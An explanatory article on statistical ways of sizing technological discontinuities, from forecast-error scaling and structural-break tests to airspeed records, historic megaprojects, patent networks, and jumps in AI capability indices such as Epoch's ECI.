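Suppose two technologies both improve by 0.05 log units a year, or about 5 per cent, and each makes a ten-year jump of 0.5 log units, an improvement of about 65 per cent. If s, the standard deviation of the residuals, is 0.1 for the first technology and 0.5 for the second, the first jump is 5 standard deviations and the second is only 1. A typical residual equals two years of progress in the first trend and ten years in the second.

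Scaling by noise also keeps a very slow trend from inflating the size of a jump. In the earlier example, a metric jumped from 600 to 800 units five years after the last record, which was a discontinuity of 95 years at a prior rate of 2 units a year and 9,995 years at 0.02. If the noise is 20 units and the old record lay on the line, the jump is 9.5 standard deviations at the faster rate and 10 at the slower one.

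When a trend is very smooth, scaling a jump by the noise can make a trivial improvement look enormous, because the number of standard deviations grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. A jump of 10 standard deviations may equal only three months of progress at the prior rate. Someone judging how far a plan has gone wrong would still want the figure in years.

### Uncertainty about the slope

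The residuals measure how far past records were from the line fitted to them. A new record lies beyond the data, where the line itself may be wrong. An error in the slope produces a larger error in the predicted value the further the line extends, and a slope estimated from few points is likely to have a larger error.

The standard error of the forecast, the typical size of the forecast's errors, includes both kinds of uncertainty. For a straight line it is:

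Standard error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

In this formula, t* is the date of the new record, t̄ is the average date of the earlier records, and the last sum adds up the squared distances of their dates from that average. The 1 accounts for the noise in the new record, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope.

The next table applies the formula to the first technology in the invented pair, whose jump was 5 standard deviations of the residuals. It assumes one record a year and varies the number of records and the time until the jump.

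| Earlier records | Jump after 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 standard errors | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

A short trend also needs a higher threshold, because s is a rough estimate when there are few records. With 50 records, 95 per cent of forecast errors should fall within 2.0 standard errors. With five records, the range widens to 3.2 standard errors, so the jump in the top left corner of the table is only just outside it.

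### Technologies as random walks

The formula assumes that each residual is independent of the one before, but surprises in the cost of a technology tend to last.

Farmer and Lafond therefore model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock whose standard deviation is K. Shocks last, so they accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, then:

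Standard error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the accumulated effect of future shocks, and the second comes from misjudging the drift. Because K is also an estimate, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1) / (m − 3), which is 2 for five yearly changes and 1.04 for 50. Errors divided by the standard error should follow Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal distribution.

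Dividing a jump by the forecast's standard error gives another way to scale it. With a drift of 0.05, K of 0.1 and ten past changes, a record ten years ahead of the forecast is 4.8 standard errors from the forecast if it comes one year after the last value, but only 0.6 if it comes after 20 years. AI Impacts' formula subtracts the years between records, but a remainder of ten years counts the same however long the wait.

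Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They estimated μ and K from six years of costs at a time, which gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with actual costs.

The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One explanation is that shocks tend to persist, so a good year often follows another good year. The researchers modeled this by adding a fraction θ of the previous year's shock to each year's change. With θ set to 0.63, the model matched the errors at nearly all horizons, and the errors then followed the t distribution well. Direct estimates of θ averaged only about 0.25, which the researchers thought might be because their series were short. There was some sign that progress was slower than forecast at horizons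 of more than 11 years.

The noise differs greatly between technologies. The following table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates to express a ten-year jump in units of K. The result is roughly the jump's size in standard errors if the jump happens within a year and the past data cover a long period.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | K | Ten-year jump in units of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 21 |
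| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 10 |
| Black-and-white televisions | 0.07 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 7 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2.5 |

A jump of ten years' progress would have been a shock in transistors but barely unusual in aluminium. The two measures still agree more often than they otherwise would, because technologies that improve faster also tend to be noisier. Across the 53 technologies, K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. By this formula, a ten-year jump is about 10 times K at an improvement rate of 0.10 and 12.5 times K at 0.50, but only about twice K at 0.004, which is close to the rate at which warships grew before the Great Eastern. Farmer and Lafond's data cover costs over a few decades, so applying the formula to such slow trends is an extrapolation. If it holds there, measuring jumps in years exaggerates the surprise most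 where AI Impacts found its largest jumps.

**Later tests.** Solar modules provide one check on the method. Farmer and Lafond started from a price of $0.82 a watt in 2013, and their central forecast for 2023 works out at about $0.30, with a standard error of roughly a factor of two either way. The actual cost in 2023 was about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*

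The same paper shows how assuming a steady drift can mislead. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4 per cent a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. These costs make up more of the total as turbines get cheaper, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the price of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. If a single trend were fitted to the total, that slowdown would look like a series of years with below-average progress.

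*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extended the error formula to forecasts based on production. An experience curve assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The team tested the method on 51 products and found that it usually forecast about as well as a trend over time, because production tends to grow exponentially. When production grows at a constant rate, the two error formulas are identical.

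The trend over time and the trend over cumulative production give different results when production surges. Suppose a product gets 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, which normally takes five years. A wartime programme then doubles cumulative production four times in one year, and the cost falls by 59 per cent. That is 20 years of progress in one year, so it counts as a discontinuity of 19 years against the time trend, although the product is exactly on its production trend. The production trend is more useful to someone who knew about the programme, provided that production drives costs down. Lafond and colleagues note that the cause can also run the other way, since a lower price raises demand.

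### Airspeed before the Fairey Delta 2

Airspeed is one of the few AI Impacts series long enough to try these methods on. On 10 March 1956 the test pilot Peter Twiss flew the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, at 1,132 miles per hour. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, he beat the old record, set the year before by an American F-100 Super Sabre, by more than 300 mph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* treats the trend as linear and counts the flight as a discontinuity of 19 years, the only one of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976.

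There were 61 official records from November 1906, when official recognition began, to the Super Sabre's 822 mph in August 1955. A least-squares line through them rises by 15.6 mph a year, and the standard deviation of the residuals is 20.4 mph. One standard deviation is therefore worth 1.3 years of progress. Extended to March 1956, the line reaches 767 mph. The Fairey Delta 2 was 365 mph above it:

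365 / 15.6 ≈ 23 years

365 / 20.4 ≈ 18 standard deviations

Allowing for uncertainty about the line lowers the second figure only to 17, because the trend is long and the forecast is short.

The result is higher than AI Impacts' 19 years mainly because the Super Sabre's record was already 64 mph above the line. This is a weakness of fitting a line to records. A new record has to beat the old one, so any official record set in March 1956 would have been at least 2.7 standard deviations above the line.

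The residuals are also far from independent. Seventeen records in a row from 1910 to 1913 lie above the line, and the next 13 lie below it. The correlation between one residual and the next is about 0.6. Lafond and colleagues warn that a good fit may be spurious if the Durbin–Watson statistic is smaller than R². The Durbin–Watson statistic is near 2 for independent residuals and falls towards 0 as neighbouring ones become alike, while R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. About half of their own series showed this warning sign when they fitted the levels directly. For airspeed, the Durbin–Watson statistic is 0.55 and R² is 0.99.

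A random walk deals with both difficulties because it starts from the last record and lets shocks persist. The next table shows the random walk applied to the official record at the end of each year, with the fitted line for comparison. The exponential versions use the logarithm of speed.

| Method | Data | Years ahead of forecast | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 1906–1955 | 23 | 17 |
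| Linear random walk | 1906–1955 | 18 | 11 |
| Linear random walk | 1945–1955 | 13 | 11 |
| Exponential random walk | 1906–1955 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Exponential random walk | 1945–1955 | 10 | 8 |

The fourth row differs from the others. The Fairey Delta 2 raised the record by 38 per cent, which looks only fairly large beside the rises of more than 40 per cent in 1909, 1910 and 1920. Early aviation is a poor guide to the noise in the 1950s, however, because growth had slowed from about 26 per cent a year before the First World War to 3 per cent a year in the decade after 1945, so no single exponential trend fits the whole period. Measured against the later decade alone, the jump is clear with either trend shape.

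Scaling by noise therefore supports the view that the flight was exceptional, but it still depends on the choices of trend shape and start date that affect the figure in years. The researcher must also decide which period's noise is relevant.

### Tests for a break in a trend

Economists have formal tests for whether a trend has changed. Trends can break in three main ways, according to Estima, a maker of statistical software. The level can shift while the slope stays the same (a pure jump), the slope can change without a sudden shift in level (a pure growth-rate change), or both can change at once.

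The oldest tests come from the economist Gregory Chow. His forecast test fits a line to the earlier data, extends it, and compares the forecast errors with the expected uncertainty. It works even with a single new point, where the statistic is the square of the jump measured in standard errors. For the Fairey Delta 2 and the fitted line, the statistic is about 300, and anything above 4 is significant at the 5 per cent level. A single point cannot show whether the level or the slope of the trend has changed.

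The test also depends on splitting the data at the right date. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, simulated 200 observations of a relationship whose level shifted after the first 100. Fitting the first 100 and forecasting the rest gave a statistic of 9.1, compared with 1.1 when there was no shift. Fitting the first 175 and forecasting the last 25 gave 1.06, so the test missed the shift because the fitted data already included it.

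Chow's breakpoint test fits one line to all the data and separate lines before and after a chosen date. With k coefficients in each line, two for a straight trend, the statistic is:

F = ((SSR one line − SSR two lines) / k) / (SSR two lines / (n − 2k))

SSR is the sum of squared residuals. A large F means two lines fit much better than one. The basic test detects a change in level, slope or both, but doesn't show which. A researcher can also let only one of them change.

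Such a test is possible for airspeed, which has nine official records from the Fairey Delta 2's in March 1956 to one in May 1965. A separate line fitted to these records starts 344 mph above the old line and rises by 98 mph a year instead of 16. F is about 1,600, and the threshold for significance is 3.1. Airspeed therefore jumped and began rising faster at the same time. AI Impacts gives the later pace as 129 mph a year, but that average starts from the Super Sabre's record and so includes the jump.

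These significance levels are too generous, because anyone who tests 1956 has already seen the jump on a graph. A fairer method tries every possible date, takes the largest F, and compares it with a higher threshold. When only one coefficient can change, Zivot gives a threshold of 8.85 instead of 3.84. The method usually skips dates in the first and last 15 per cent of the data, where there are too few points on one side to fit a separate line. Even with all the official records up to 1976, that rule excludes the Fairey Delta 2, because 61 of the 71 records came before it. Some tests search the ends too, but Casini and Perron (2018) say in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that these tests usually perform poorly in small samples.

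*Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) addresses trends with several breaks at unknown dates. Its method finds the break dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals. Trying every combination of dates would take too long with more than a few breaks, so the algorithm first calculates the fit for every possible segment, of which there are at most n(n + 1)/2 for n observations, and then finds the best way to join segments.

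| Test | Date of break | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Chow forecast test | Chosen in advance | Any departure from the old line, without showing which kind |
| Chow breakpoint test | Chosen in advance | Level, slope or both |
| Largest F over all dates | One unknown date | Level, slope or both |
| Bai and Perron | Several unknown dates | Level alone, or level and slope together |

The standard version of the last method cannot find a change of slope in which the two lines meet, according to Estima's *BAIPERRON Procedure*. It also needs a minimum length for each segment. If that length is one point, the method tends to pick out individual outliers, and if it is longer, the method cannot find a jump until more records follow it.

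Even 40 observations may not be enough to show whether a trend has a break. In an analysis of British inflation from 1948 to 1987 in Estima's guide, one common criterion favours breaks in 1967 and 1975, while a stricter one favours none. Many of AI Impacts' trends have far fewer points.

### Short and irregular series

The trend before AlexNet has only two points, and a line through two points leaves no residuals from which to estimate the noise. With three points, a new record would have to be almost 13 standard errors from the line to fall outside the 95 per cent range. In AI Impacts' data, the prior trend has three points for the Pyramid of Djoser, five for nuclear weapons and seven for the superconductor of 1987.

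Very large jumps can be clear without scaling them by the noise. On a logarithmic scale, the first nuclear weapons were a jump about six times as large as the whole improvement in explosives over the previous 1,142 years. No plausible estimate of the noise would make that jump ordinary. The methods would help most with moderate jumps in short series, where the data support them least.

Correlated errors make a series less informative than its length suggests. The French pilot Jules Védrines set three airspeed records on three consecutive days in 1912, all in the same type of aircraft, so they barely count as independent measurements of the state of aviation. Casini and Perron warn that strong correlation between errors can also distort break tests. They describe a test by Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu for changes in level or slope that works whether shocks are temporary or permanent, but it needs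 a reasonably long series.

Very large shocks may also be more common than a bell curve implies. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of this in their cost data, but the official airspeed record rose by 137 mph in 1945, nearly five standard deviations above the average yearly change. A bell curve would produce a rise that large in about one year in a million. It happened because nobody had set an official record since 1939, so six years of wartime progress entered the list at once. That year accounts for almost half of the variance in the linear random walk. A result of 11 standard errors is therefore good evidence that the usual process did not produce the Fairey Delta 2's jump, but converting it into a probability using a bell curve would give an absurdly small number.

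Keeping only records also hides some of the noise. A record series cannot fall, so a bad year appears only as a year without a record. The series also omits anything outside the rules. In November 1947 Chuck Yeager secretly flew the Bell X-1 rocket plane at 891 mph. If that flight counted, the Fairey Delta 2 would have been less than four years early by AI Impacts' formula instead of 19. One reason to leave it out is that a bomber carried the X-1 into the air, and AI Impacts understood its series to cover aircraft that take off under their own power. Residuals calculated from the official list cannot show how much the result depends on that rule.

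AI Impacts considered adding a measure of this kind. Its spreadsheet has an empty column for the years of progress in a jump divided by the error to expect when extrapolating over the same period, with a note about whether to add something like it. The researchers made a similar comparison informally when they judged which discontinuities were "robust". In their notes, they describe the George Washington Bridge's jump as larger than the noise and the uncertainty in the trend, and the ten-year jump of the steamship Oregon in 1884 as perhaps no larger than the noise. Of the two, they counted only the bridge as robust. They also counted the Fairey Delta 2 as robust, which agrees with every row of the airspeed table except the exponential trend from 1906, where it is a borderline case.

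## Other ways to size a jump

In 1876 Rouen Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure in existence, beating the previous record by less than 3 per cent. In 1957 metal pellets shot into space went 645 times as far from Earth as anything had gone before. The cathedral's jump equalled 307 years of progress at the prior rate, while the pellets' jump equalled only 35. Most people would call the pellets the greater advance, and they are also well ahead by other measures of a jump's size.

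### Multiples and shares

Besides sizes in years, AI Impacts tabulated each new record as a multiple of the old one, and the base-10 logarithm of that multiple. The logarithm gives the same ranking but counts a tenfold improvement as 1 and a hundredfold improvement as 2. AI Impacts also divided each discontinuity's size in years by the length of the prior trend. The table gives these measures for eight events, with ranks in brackets.

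| Event | Years early | Multiple of old record | Logarithm of multiple | Years early / length of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 (tallest ever) | 9,449 (1) | 1.8 (7) | 0.25 | 0.80 (7) |
| Pyramid of Djoser | 8,510 (2) | 4.8 (5) | 0.68 | 1.4 (6) |
| First nuclear weapons | 6,802 (3) | 2,432 (1) | 3.39 | 6.0 (3) |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 2,083 (4) | 32 (4) | 1.51 | 139 (1) |
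| First intercontinental missile | 524 (5) | 35 (3) | 1.54 | 64 (2) |
| Rouen Cathedral, 1876 (tallest standing) | 307 (6) | 1.03 (8) | 0.01 | 0.03 (8) |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 140 (7) | 2.7 (6) | 0.42 | 1.9 (5) |
| Pellets, 1957 | 35 (8) | 645 (2) | 2.81 | 2.3 (4) |

The two measures differ most for these eight events. Ranking the ten large robust events by years or by multiples gives much the same order. The Pyramid of Djoser ranks first by years and sixth by multiples, but no other event moves more than two places.

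Rouen Cathedral counts as a 307-year jump because the prior trend was slow. The height of the tallest standing structure had grown by an average of 1.2 centimetres a year since 10,000 BC, so another 3.7 metres equalled about 309 years of progress, or 307 after subtracting the two years since the previous record. Four others of AI Impacts' 39 large discontinuities also raised the record by less than 10 per cent. All five concern the height of structures, and Grace judged none of them robust.

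The altitude record that the pellets broke had been rising much faster. It went from 85 kilometres in 1942 to 1,340 in 1957, doubling about every 3.7 years. At that rate, the pellets' 645-fold increase, a little over nine doublings, represents 35 years of progress. Grace counts this jump as robust, though she notes that it would have been less surprising to somebody who followed only liquid-fuelled rockets.

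Only three of the 88 discontinuities raised a record more than a hundredfold. AI Impacts classes two of them, the pellets and the 1999 slow-light experiment, as moderate. Apollo 8 carried people to 377,349 kilometres, about 276 times the previous record for human altitude, but was only five years early.

One weakness of multiples is that they can depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of when to measure. AI Impacts used the pellets' height one day after launch, when they were still travelling. That height implies a speed of 10 kilometres a second. At that speed, the pellets would have beaten the old record by a factor of 27 after an hour (about 18 years of progress) and 1,290 after two days (about 38 years). Measuring after two days instead of an hour therefore increases the multiple 48-fold but only about doubles the figure in years.

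A multiple also depends on which dimension a researcher measures. The Great Eastern was almost twice as long as the ships before it, but it had six times the tonnage of the largest warship, because tonnage grows roughly with the cube of length. If ships grew exponentially and kept their proportions, the jump would equal the same number of years whether measured by length or tonnage.

A jump's size in years measures how surprising its date was, while the multiple measures how much better the new technology was than its predecessors. The multiple matters more to someone who has to use the technology or face it in a war, and who may not care how slowly its predecessors improved.

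Dividing the years by the length of the trend shows how large the jump was beside the history the researcher counted. For a linear trend, the formula becomes:

Size / length of trend = (m1 − ml) / (ml − m0) − (t1 − tl) / (tl − t0)

The first fraction compares the jump with all earlier progress along the trend, and the second, which is usually small, adjusts for the time since the last record. YBa2Cu3O7 added 58 K to a record that had risen 30.85 K since 1911, so the jump was nearly twice as large as all earlier progress. Rouen Cathedral added less than 3 per cent to the height builders had gained since 10,000 BC. If that gain had taken ten times as long, the cathedral's jump would be about ten times as large in years but almost the same as a fraction of past progress.

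This measure still depends on the start date. The Eiffel Tower's jump is 0.8 times the length of a trend that begins in 10,000 BC. For the tallest standing structures, with a trend that begins in 1874, the jump is far smaller in years but 5.4 times the length of the trend. The ratio is higher because a late start leaves less past progress to compare the jump with. The telegraph cable has the highest value in the last column of the table because AI Impacts compared it with only 15 years of steamship progress, from 11 to 14 knots.

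### How long a record stands

All of these measures compare a jump with the progress before it. A researcher can instead count the years until the record was next broken, as Sempere did for the length of the Great Eastern. The ship was 211 metres long in 1858, and no ship was longer until the liner Oceanic in 1899, so *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* gives the discontinuity as 41 years.

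This method requires choosing a metric, but it needs no prior trend and so no choice of trend shape or start date. According to AI Impacts, another liner, the Celtic, passed the Great Eastern's gross tonnage in 1901, and the Imperator passed the Great Eastern's capacity of 4,000 passengers in 1913. The wait was 41, 43 or 55 years, depending on the metric. These figures vary much less than the 11 to 1,787 years that different trend shapes give for the ship's tonnage.

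The two approaches can rank events very differently, as the next table shows. The Great Eastern's figures use two different measures of tonnage.

| Event | Years early | Years until the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 8,510 | about 40 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 2,083 | 8 |
| Great Eastern | about 400 | 43 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 351 | 18 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 140 | less than 1 |
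| George Washington Bridge | 132 | 6 |
| Great Pyramid | less than 10 | nearly 4,000 |

The Great Pyramid, at 146.5 metres, was the last of five record-breaking pyramids that the Egyptians built within about a century. It continued a fast recent trend, so AI Impacts does not count it as a discontinuity. Yet, as Grace points out, nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. By contrast, the superconductor of 1987 was far ahead of the old trend, but it set off a rush of research into similar materials and lost its record within the year.

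A long wait can mean that rivals could not match a record, or that they had no reason to try. The Great Eastern's owners meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but the demand never came. Grace reports that its holds were never full and that it ran at a loss for years before a new owner used it to lay telegraph cables. Its first voyage to America took in $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000. When a rock tore open the outer hull, no dry dock in the United States was large enough for the repair. A shipbuilder with the skill to build a longer ship could have seen these problems and decided against it. Part of the 41-year wait was probably the time it took for trade and harbours to grow enough to support such a ship.

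Money affected the telegraph too. The first cable worked for only about a month, and Grace attributes most of the eight-year gap before the next one to a lack of support. In the last of those years, the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of cable when it broke and they lost the end at sea.

The quality of old records matters as well. Sempere's main data cover European passenger ships from the 19th century onwards. He left out ancient ships because their sizes are poorly recorded, but he mentions the Thalamegos, a 115-metre vessel from about 200 BC. He writes that nothing in Europe surpassed it until the Great Eastern, which would give it a wait of more than 2,000 years, though few people would conclude that ancient shipbuilders were that far ahead of everyone else.

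Counting forwards also means waiting for the record to be broken. Until then, the method gives only a minimum size for the jump, so it cannot tell planners how big a new jump is when they would most like to know.

### Breaks in knowledge

Some researchers define a discontinuity by what engineers knew rather than how well their products performed. In *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, Park and Magee (2016) looked for inventions that combined separate lines of knowledge and shaped later developments.

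Park and Magee first considered definitions based on performance. One, from 1998, requires the potential for a five- to tenfold improvement in performance and a 30 to 50 per cent reduction in cost. On performance alone, five of AI Impacts' ten large robust events would qualify: the Great Eastern, both telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. But Park and Magee argue that technologies improve exponentially over the long run, and that an apparent leap in a fast-moving field may only reflect missing data. They knew of no statistically reliable discontinuity in performance. Their argument is stronger for fields that improve quickly than for slow ones such as explosives.

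Park and Magee's method uses patents, which cite the earlier patents they build on. These citations form a network, and from it the researchers calculate each patent's persistence, or how much of its knowledge later patents inherit through chains of citations. The main paths are the routes through the network that connect the most persistent patents. A patent where several main paths meet has brought different lines of work together. The score is:

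Score = PATH / (1 + BWDCIT + PATH) × P

PATH is the number of main paths that converge on the patent, BWDCIT is the number of earlier patents in the field that it cites, and P is its persistence. The score divides by the citations because a patent that cites many others will touch several main paths by accident. If three main paths converge on a patent that cites four earlier patents, its score is 3/8 of its persistence.

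Park and Magee used artificial networks with a known answer to compare this score with four others: the number of citations a patent receives, its persistence, the product of those two, and a measure of how weakly it connects to earlier important patents.

Each test began with two unconnected patent networks covering 30 years. The number of patents grew by about 5 per cent a year, and each patent received three citations on average, though a few received far more. The researchers then chose a highly persistent patent from around the 12th year and made it the first to cite work from both networks. After that, citations between the networks became steadily more common until the two fields merged. The chosen patent was the planted discontinuity, which a good score should rank near the top.

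They ran 100 simulations at each of five network sizes, from 600 to 30,000 patents. The combined score ranked the planted patent first in 65 to 84 per cent of runs, depending on the size, and among the top three in 96 to 99 per cent. No other score did as well. The measure of weak connections to the past did worst, although it is based on a well-known theory in which each new technological paradigm breaks with the last.

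The success is less impressive than it sounds, because Park and Magee gave the planted patent the same two features that make up the score, a meeting of separate lines of work and high persistence. They acknowledge that they somewhat expected the result.

The combined score was also tested on 33,575 real patents on magnetic data storage. In the 1990s, hard disks began to use read heads based on giant magnetoresistance, which made them much more sensitive to magnetic fields. The discoverers of the effect won the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physics. Histories of the field identify three key patents, which the combined score ranked 2nd, 5th and 11th.

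That is a striking result among so many patents, but persistence multiplied by citations ranked the same three patents 1st, 5th and 6th, so it does not show that the combined score is the best of the five. Park and Magee still recommend the combined score because it did much better in the simulation. They acknowledge that one field is not enough to settle how to use it.

The new heads were a break in knowledge but not a large jump in performance. The old heads could handle up to 3.3 gigabits per square inch, and the new ones more than 10. Storage density was already growing by about 35 per cent a year, so a threefold gain was worth less than four years of progress. AI Impacts would not have counted it as even a moderate discontinuity. But density began to grow faster in the mid-1990s, so the break in knowledge may have raised the growth rate instead.

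The patent score ranks inventions within one field, but it has no unit a planner could use. A score of 123 in magnetic storage does not correspond to any number of years or improvement in a product. The score also relies on later citations, so it works poorly for recent inventions, as does the time until a record falls.

### Judging without measuring

AI Impacts had chosen technologies that seemed likely to jump, so its work didn't show how often technologies in general do. In 2020 Sempere tried to find out by taking 50 technologies, including aviation, radar, condoms and roller coasters, from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list's editors had presumably not chosen entries for their sudden progress. Sempere read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged for himself whether it had jumped.

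He concluded that 19 of the technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of the big ones would prove large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. That is a quarter of the 32 per cent that AI Impacts found among its own trends.

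Sempere also estimated how long jumps take to arrive. He excluded printing and counted the years from the start of each technology or from 1750, whichever was later, to its first big discontinuity. The average was 88 years, so he put the yearly chance of a big discontinuity at roughly 1 per cent for a technology that has one at some point.

Sempere's judgements mixed several kinds of change. A later critic of his list objected that aviation, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, had gone from nothing to something, a kind of change that AI Impacts sets aside. The critic also thought the petroleum boom might only reflect how much oil people used, which nobody had previously been working hard to increase. Sempere counted the MOSFET, the type of transistor behind modern chips, as a possible big discontinuity. Another commenter pointed to data in which computing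 power per dollar grew at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented in 1959. Sempere suspected that his interest in the subject made him too ready to see jumps.

To test the suggestion that broad fields would contain more jumps, Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow fields. He found big discontinuities in 24 per cent of each group, and medium ones in 29 per cent of the broad fields and 10 per cent of the narrow ones.

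The two projects had eight technologies in common. Sempere had marked seven as plausibly having a big discontinuity and the eighth as a "maybe" of medium size. AI Impacts found discontinuities in three of the eight. All three were large and robust, and all were among Sempere's seven.

Sempere took this as a sign that he was roughly right. He calculated that if the true rate were 32 per cent, a sample of eight would contain three discontinuities 27 per cent of the time and two 28 per cent of the time. But many other rates fit a sample of eight about as well. A 95 per cent confidence interval for three in eight runs from about 9 to 76 per cent.

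The overlap is more useful as a check on Sempere's guess that measurement would confirm a third of his big discontinuities. It confirmed three of the seven in the overlap, which is close to his guess, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 10 to 82 per cent. Applied to all 12, that means between one and ten large robust discontinuities, or 2 to 20 per cent of the 50 technologies. This range assumes that the seven were typical of the 12, although AI Impacts had picked them because they looked promising. It also leaves out any jumps Sempere missed, which can barely be estimated from the overlap because it includes only one technology that he had not rated big.

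## Applying the measure to AI capability trends

AI Impacts' study includes one long data series for an AI ability, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other and rates them on the Elo scale, where only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A program rated 200 Elo points above its opponent should win about three quarters of the match points.

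The largest jump in the series, in about 2007, equaled four to five years of progress at the prior rate, well short of the ten-year threshold. In 2018, AI Impacts estimated the jump at a bit over five years and used it to illustrate a discontinuity. AlexNet's jump in image recognition was similar in size.

People also suggested AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, as a jump in one system's ability to play several games. AI Impacts had not checked this, and doubted whether anyone had been working on that metric before. It said one substantial jump in recent AI, on a metric people had been trying to improve, would make it expect more.

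### From index points to months

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each AI model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Many benchmarks are necessary because each one is useful only until models reach the top of its scale, which usually takes one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation estimates three things together: the capability C of each model, and the difficulty D and slope α of each benchmark. They are linked by this formula:

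Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Scores rise with capability along a curve of the same shape as the one used for Elo ratings, with the benchmark's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly they rise. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on one with a slope of 0.08.

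The index has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and that of GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. If the trend is linear, the choice of these two values doesn't affect a jump's size in months. An exponential trend would make no sense because the index has no true zero.

Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to the record-setting models of the earlier kind. The first line rises by 14 points a year and the second by 6. Points become months in one step:

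Months ahead = 12 × points above trend / points per year

Ten points above the trend are therefore worth about 9 months at the faster rate and 20 months at the slower one.

### Whether the pace changed

Using the faster rate assumes that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by comparing eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and used it to predict later scores. They then added the next score and repeated the process. They ranked the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each cut-off, and checked whether leaving out a single model would change which curve ranked first. They also repeated the comparison with scores interpolated between releases, so that more frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster progress.

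They did this for four metrics: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Progress had accelerated on the first three. Two separate lines fitted best overall, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training them for. But the data include only about a year of models from before the change, so the comparison could easily have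 missed a break.

The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. Several curves that bend upwards predicted the scores nearly as well as the two lines, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Using 15 points instead of 14 barely affects a calculation for a recent model, but using 8 instead of 6 matters more for the models of 2024.

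On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the new trend line was 4.7 points above the old one, a one-off jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' formula gives a much larger result for o1-mini, the better of those models, putting it about two years ahead of the prior rate. The record rose by 3.8 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3 points a year, and then by another 6.6 points in the 12 weeks to o1-mini.

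The results differ because five of the ten models on Epoch AI's earlier line came out after o1-mini. These models kept improving without the new method, so the old rate looks faster in hindsight than it did in September 2024. Two years better reflects how surprised someone following the records at the time would have been. It is also the largest figure in this section for a language model measured against the pace at the time of its release, though it is still far below ten years.

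### The models of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an ECI score of 174 for the model, five points above the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They noted that this was more than would be expected from the trend in reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

That trend comes from 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extended to 9 November, it reaches 167.9, so Fable 5.2 was 6.1 points above it:

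12 × 6.1 / 14.2 ≈ 5 months

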